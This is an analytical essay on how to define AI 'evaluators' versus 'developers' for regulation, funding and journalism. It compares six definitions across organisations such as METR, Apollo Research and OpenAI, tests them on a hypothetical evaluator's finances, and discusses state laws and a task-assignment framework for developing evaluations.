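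3. No training: an organisation is an evaluator if it assesses AI models and trains none. This resembles the rule for type A inspection bodies in ISO/IEC 17020.
4. Compute threshold: an organisation is an evaluator if it assesses AI models and has never itself used more than 10^26 operations to train one. The figure comes from the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which use it to define frontier developers, not evaluators.
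5. Release or control: an organisation is a developer if it releases a model or controls the weights of one that other people use, and an evaluator if it assesses models without doing either. The part about release is close to the EU's definition of a provider.
6. Case by case: an organisation is an independent evaluator of a particular model if it had no part in building that model and has no material stake in it. California's SB 813, as printed by GovBuddy, similarly judges independence in relation to "the party being assessed".

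A stake in a model includes a stake in the company that owns it. A stake is material if a reasonable outsider would expect it to impair the assessor's judgement. This test is adapted from California's AB 1405.

### Seven organisations under the six definitions

| Organisation | Main output | Main income | No training | Compute threshold | Release or control | Case by case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
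| METR | Evaluator | Evaluator | Unclear | Evaluator | Evaluator | Independent of most models |
| Epoch AI | Neither | Neither | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator | Unclear for its clients' models |
| Apollo Research | Evaluator | Unclear | Not an evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator | Depends on the model |
| UK AI Security Institute | Evaluator | Evaluator | Not an evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator | Independent of most models |
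| Scale AI | Neither | Neither | Not an evaluator | Evaluator | Developer | Rarely independent |
| Cognition | Neither | Neither | Not an evaluator | Probably an evaluator | Developer | Rarely independent |
| OpenAI | Developer | Developer | Not an evaluator | Not an evaluator | Developer | Rarely independent |

The definitions agree fully only about OpenAI. METR's one doubtful cell comes from a test in which Claude Mythos 5.2 had to train a small language model. On a literal reading, METR's evaluation produced a new model, but a sensible rule would ignore models made only to complete a test.

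Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute break the no-training rule more clearly. Apollo helped to train models for its research on reward-seeking and covert behaviour. In 2025 the UK institute worked with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, to train language models on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. EleutherAI published the weights, so under the release definition it is the developer and the institute is still an evaluator. The institute also produces tools and guidance for other evaluators, such as the Engineering Playbook mentioned in UK AISI (2026). This work supports evaluation and does not change the institute's main output.

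Outsiders do not know whether Apollo's main source of income is evaluations, grants or its monitoring product. If the product came to provide most of its income, Apollo would count as a software company under the income definition, not as an evaluator or a developer, even if most of its staff still tested models.

Epoch AI is neither an evaluator nor a developer under the output and income definitions because it mainly collects data and makes forecasts. It counts as an evaluator under the next three because it tests some models and, as far as is publicly known, does not train or release any. These labels do not really conflict, since the first two definitions describe what Epoch AI specialises in and the other three only establish that it is not a developer. The case-by-case definition gives no clear answer for its clients because Epoch AI does not publish what each lab pays.

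The definitions differ most in how they classify Scale AI and Cognition. Scale mainly sells data, but it fine-tuned Defense Llama and offers it to government users, which makes it a developer under the release definition. Cognition mainly sells Devin, an agent that can run on other companies' models. It has also trained coding models for its customers, including SWE-1.5 in 2025, which it built on an open model. Both companies publish rankings, and neither is known to have used 10^26 operations on training, so the compute threshold puts them in the same category as METR. This is a bad result because few readers would expect a term that covers METR to also cover a company whose benchmark tests the kind of work its own product does.

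Brundage and colleagues define frontier developers as companies that train frontier models from scratch or significantly extend a model's capabilities, either by further training or by adding major features such as tool use. Cognition could therefore qualify through the features it adds, regardless of its training. A company does not qualify merely by hosting a service on which customers fine-tune models themselves. The tool-use criterion needs some care because METR also gives models tools when it connects them to a scaffold, though it does so to run tests rather than to make a product, as Cognition does.

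Even METR's undisputed label covers two kinds of work. METR produces evidence when it tests models, and analyses evidence when it reviews Anthropic's risk reports. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* argues that the two probably take very different skills, and calls it odd that so many papers on AI auditing treat them as one activity. On this view, the people who test a lab's security have little reason to work in the same organisation as those who judge its overall risk. The output definition would give the same label to METR, to a firm that only attacks security systems and to a panel that only reads other people's results.

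### An evaluator with a $20 million budget

The evaluator from the earlier example, which fine-tunes a model for a bank, might have an annual income of $20 million. Donors give $14 million for evaluation, labs pay $4 million in evaluation fees, and the bank pays $2 million for training. Staff time is divided in the same proportions, so about 90% of it goes to evaluation. The bank controls the finished model. The evaluator is assessing a model from a lab that pays $500,000 of those fees. This is 2.5% of the evaluator's income, which is probably too little to be a material stake.

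Only the no-training definition excludes this organisation as an evaluator. The table shows the effect of changing one fact. In the last row, the client is still the lab from the row above, because the evaluator has to be assessing that client's model.

| Situation | Main output | Main income | No training | Compute threshold | Release or control | Case by case, for the model under assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
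| Starting point | Evaluator | Evaluator | Not an evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator | Independent |
| Training rises to 60% of income | Depends on staff time | Developer | Not an evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator | Independent |
| The training client is a frontier lab | Evaluator | Evaluator | Not an evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator | Independent |
| The evaluator assesses that lab's model | Evaluator | Evaluator | Not an evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator | Not independent |

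Training can reach 60% of income in two ways. If total income stays at $20 million, training brings in $12 million and other income falls from $18 million to $8 million. If other income stays at $18 million, income from training must rise to $27 million, for a total of $45 million. The income label changes in both cases, although in the second the organisation has as much money for evaluation as before.

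The output label may not change, because training uses so much computing. If the organisation spends $20 million of the $27 million on computing, it has $7 million left for training staff. If it spends $4 million of its evaluation money on computing, it has $14 million left for evaluators. At equal pay, a third of its staff time goes on training, so it is still an evaluator by output but a developer by income. If training needed only $3 million of computing, the organisation would spend $24 million on training staff and $14 million on evaluators, and both labels would be "developer".

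This growth does not take the evaluator over the compute threshold. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, $20 million buys about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. Even if the evaluator uses all of those operations on one model, the total is roughly a seventh of the threshold.

Each of the five fixed definitions would give the evaluator the same label if its client were a frontier lab instead of a bank, which is a serious weakness. Training a model on a bank's letters hardly affects the AI frontier, but a lab might be paying for further training that extends a frontier model's capabilities. Under the definition used by Brundage and colleagues, the evaluator could then become a frontier developer through a contract worth only a tenth of its income.

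The last change reverses only the case-by-case label. If the evaluator is assessing the model it trained, it clearly helped build it. If it is assessing another of the lab's models, the label depends on whether a $2 million contract is a material stake. The contract and $500,000 in evaluation fees would together make up 12.5% of the evaluator's income. Most outsiders would probably call that material, but the evaluator would have an incentive to argue otherwise.

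### How each definition goes wrong

| Definition | Wrongly includes | Wrongly excludes | Easiest way to game it | Cost of checking | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main output | Evaluators with a large training business on the side | Good evaluation units inside consulting firms | Reclassify staff | High | Good |
| Main income | Evaluators that use donations to train models for release | Evaluators that have a bad year for grants | Move the training to a subsidiary | Medium | Poor |
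| No training | Companies that sell training tasks and also publish rankings | Apollo Research and the UK institute | Pay somebody else to do the training | High | Good, until the first small experiment |
| Compute threshold | Scale AI and probably Cognition | Hardly anyone | Split the training between organisations | Medium | Poor over several years |
| Release or control | Companies that only train models for clients | Researchers who publish deliberately flawed models | Let the client release the model | Low | Fairly good |
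| Case by case | Evaluators biased by something other than money or past work | Evaluators with a trivial part in building the model | Keep each contract just below "material" | High | Changes with each contract |

Some mistakes in this table matter more than others. Apollo might lose some donations or an embedded role if it were wrongly called a developer. Wrongly calling an organisation independent could lead people to trust a dangerous model. The no-training rule leads to both kinds of mistake, because it excludes Apollo but would count Mechanize as an evaluator if Mechanize began ranking its customers' models.

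The compute threshold as written in the statutes might include too many developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, deals with modified models more directly than California's law does. If an unaffiliated person modifies a model, the company that trained the original is not the frontier developer of the new version, and the person who modified it is one only if they meet the definition "with respect to that modified or derivative version". But neither the amendment nor California's law clearly settles whether a small organisation that fine-tunes a very large model has to count the compute used in the original training. The fourth definition avoids this problem by including the word "itself", so that only the organisation's own compute counts.

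An evaluator could get around most of the fixed definitions by using a subsidiary. The evaluator with $27 million in training contracts could move them to a new company that it owns, which would cut its own share of income from training from 60% to zero. A good definition would therefore count affiliates. The Illinois amendment counts them when adding up a developer's revenue, and its definition of "affiliates" includes any person under common control, even indirectly. SB 813 addresses an IVO's dependence on the assessed party "or its affiliates" but does not mention the IVO's own affiliates.

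The case-by-case definition is harder to game in this way, because a profitable subsidiary still gives its owner a stake in the client. Its weak points are the words "part" and "material". Any useful evaluator affects the models it tests, since developers fix some of the faults it reports. If reporting a fault counted as taking part in building the model, the best evaluators would be the first to stop qualifying as independent. The definition should therefore count designing or carrying out a fix as taking part, but not describing a fault.

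The case-by-case definition also misses some sources of bias. Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators may have opinions about AI, but want them to begin without a preferred result, and warn that ideology can affect which evidence an expert notices. They also support requiring people to step aside if they or their immediate family hold shares in the company. An organisation with no material stake of its own could still send an evaluator whose spouse owns $1 million of the company's stock.

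Independence is also a matter of degree, while the definition gives a yes or no. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) places assessments on two axes, independence and how specific the inquiry is. A very specific inquiry with little independence can still be useful. For example, a lab's own staff may be best placed to find out why a particular safeguard failed. The case-by-case label should therefore come with an account of who controlled the work.

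The main practical objection to judging each case separately is the work it takes. If an evaluator assesses 12 models from five labs in a year, a fixed label needs one check. The case-by-case definition needs 12 checks on whether the evaluator helped build the models and at least five on its stakes in the labs. Charnock and colleagues suggest that agreements for embedded assessments could include conflict-of-interest disclosures. The evaluator would then do much of this work in advance, but outsiders would still have to trust the disclosures.

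Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* reports that the field has no shared definition of independence or of a conflict of interest. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients can't tell which firms can do the work. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN argued that somebody outside the relationship has to confirm an assessor's independence. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company and co-wrote the paper by Kalkar and colleagues, said that being a purely independent evaluator was "nearly impossible". Fathom and these three people all work in or campaign for this market, so they have an interest in more official recognition for it, but their complaint is easy to believe because nobody can check a label consistently if every firm defines it differently.

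California will make some checks easier. Under SB 813, designated IVOs must report each year on changes to their funding or governance that are relevant to their independence. Their first report is not due until at least 12 months after designation, so a new conflict could go unreported until then. According to CalMatters, the state's register of AI auditors, due by 2029, will provide public information about each auditor and a way to report misconduct.

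Main income is the least stable definition over short periods. An evaluator might earn $4 million a year in evaluation fees and $5 million from training models, and receive a $28 million grant every other year. Training would provide about 14% of its income in one year and 56% in the next, so its classification would switch between evaluator and developer even though its work stayed the same. Averaging income over several years would mostly fix this.

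The compute threshold holds up better from year to year but becomes outdated over longer periods. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $17 million after five years. More organisations could then cross the threshold, while better training methods would let others build equally capable models below it.

### Which definition suits whom

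A regulator needs at least two definitions, one for deciding who has a developer's duties and another for deciding who may assess a developer. The compute threshold is a workable starting point for duties, since it gives companies a number to plan around. The case-by-case definition is better for choosing assessors. Illinois combines the two approaches. Computing power and revenue determine who must have an audit, and the ban on financial interests limits who may carry it out. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out that California and New York only make large developers describe how they use third parties, without requiring an audit.

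A regulator that licenses assessors still labels them, but the label can be narrow. Kalkar and colleagues want a designation to cover particular categories of work, so that an IVO approved to assess AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be allowed to assess cyberattack capabilities. They would also limit each finding to a particular system and use. The same model might need an independent evaluation for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails.

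The main-output definition suits donors best, because a donor funding evaluation wants to know what the organisation's staff will do with the money. A large donor can ask for figures on staff time that outsiders never see. The donor should also ask whether the training work pays its full costs. If the evaluator charges the bank $2 million for work that costs $2.5 million, donations may be covering the other $500,000, even though little has changed according to every label in the table. A small donor who can't get such figures could use published income as a rough substitute.

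For a journalist, the case-by-case definition is the most useful, because a news story is usually about one assessment. Readers learn much more from a short sentence explaining that the evaluator trained an earlier version of the model, or that the lab approved the text, than from the label "independent evaluator" alone. Journalists should also be careful about what they infer from author credits, since Adan and colleagues record co-authorship separately from independence.

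A job-seeker should also start with main output, but consider the team's as well as the organisation's. In the evaluator with $45 million in income, one new employee might spend all week testing models for dangerous capabilities while another trains models for a lab. For people who want to avoid advancing AI capabilities, the no-training definition is less useful than asking who will use the team's work and whether a lab may train on it. The definition would steer them away from some safety research and would not warn them about a company that sells training tasks. The answers may change during a career, so the organisation's plans for new income matter too.

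### Assigning tasks instead of labels

Another approach is to decide who should do each piece of work instead of labelling organisations. In a January 2025 paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Thurnherr and colleagues propose this for developing evaluations, which means designing the tests rather than running them or interpreting the results. A government institute could develop a test itself, develop it jointly with contractors, fund a third party to do so, or leave it to an AI company.

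The abstract refers to nine criteria for choosing among these, although the section that sets them out numbers eight. Four concern the risk:

- the expertise needed to understand it, such as knowledge of virology;
- the sensitivity of the information, including whether developers of the test need security clearance;
- the urgency of having a test;
- the incentives of whoever develops the test, which should match the public interest more closely as the possible harm grows.

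The other four concern the method:

- the level of access to the model;
- the cost;
- the technical skills needed, such as knowledge of how to bring out a model's abilities;
- how easily outsiders can verify that the test works, which depends partly on its documentation.

The worked examples in the paper also consider how uncertain the risk is and how far the methods have been standardised.

Thurnherr and colleagues first apply the criteria to identify which organisations can develop the test. They then choose the most suitable of these by asking which would be quickest and which is independent enough given the seriousness of the risk. If a capable organisation has a conflict of interest, the government should ask whether it could detect a faulty test and how long that would take.

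One of their examples is a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. They assign it to government institutes because it may require classified information and extensive access to the model. Another test measures how much a model helps people who are working only with unclassified information. This test requires biological expertise but little access to the model, unless the developer plans to release the weights. They propose that governments fund several third parties to develop it, and possibly require AI companies to develop some tests of their own that outsiders can verify. They reach the same conclusion for cyberattack tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs.

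This approach avoids some of the worst results of the fixed definitions. The hypothetical evaluator could develop the unclassified biology test whether 10% or 60% of its income came from training, as long as it had the skills and a public body could check the test. It would probably not get the classified test, however independent it was. Even OpenAI could contribute a test without having to count as an evaluator.

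However, the criteria leave a lot to judgement. Thurnherr and colleagues do not weight them, and accept that their framework is not detailed enough to settle every decision. A government in a hurry could favour the fastest organisation, while one worried about bias could choose a slower one, and both could cite the same criteria. Verification is also easier for some tests than for others. A public body can rerun a set of cybersecurity tasks fairly cheaply, but checking a study of how much a model helps novices in biology might mean recruiting new participants and repeating most of the work.
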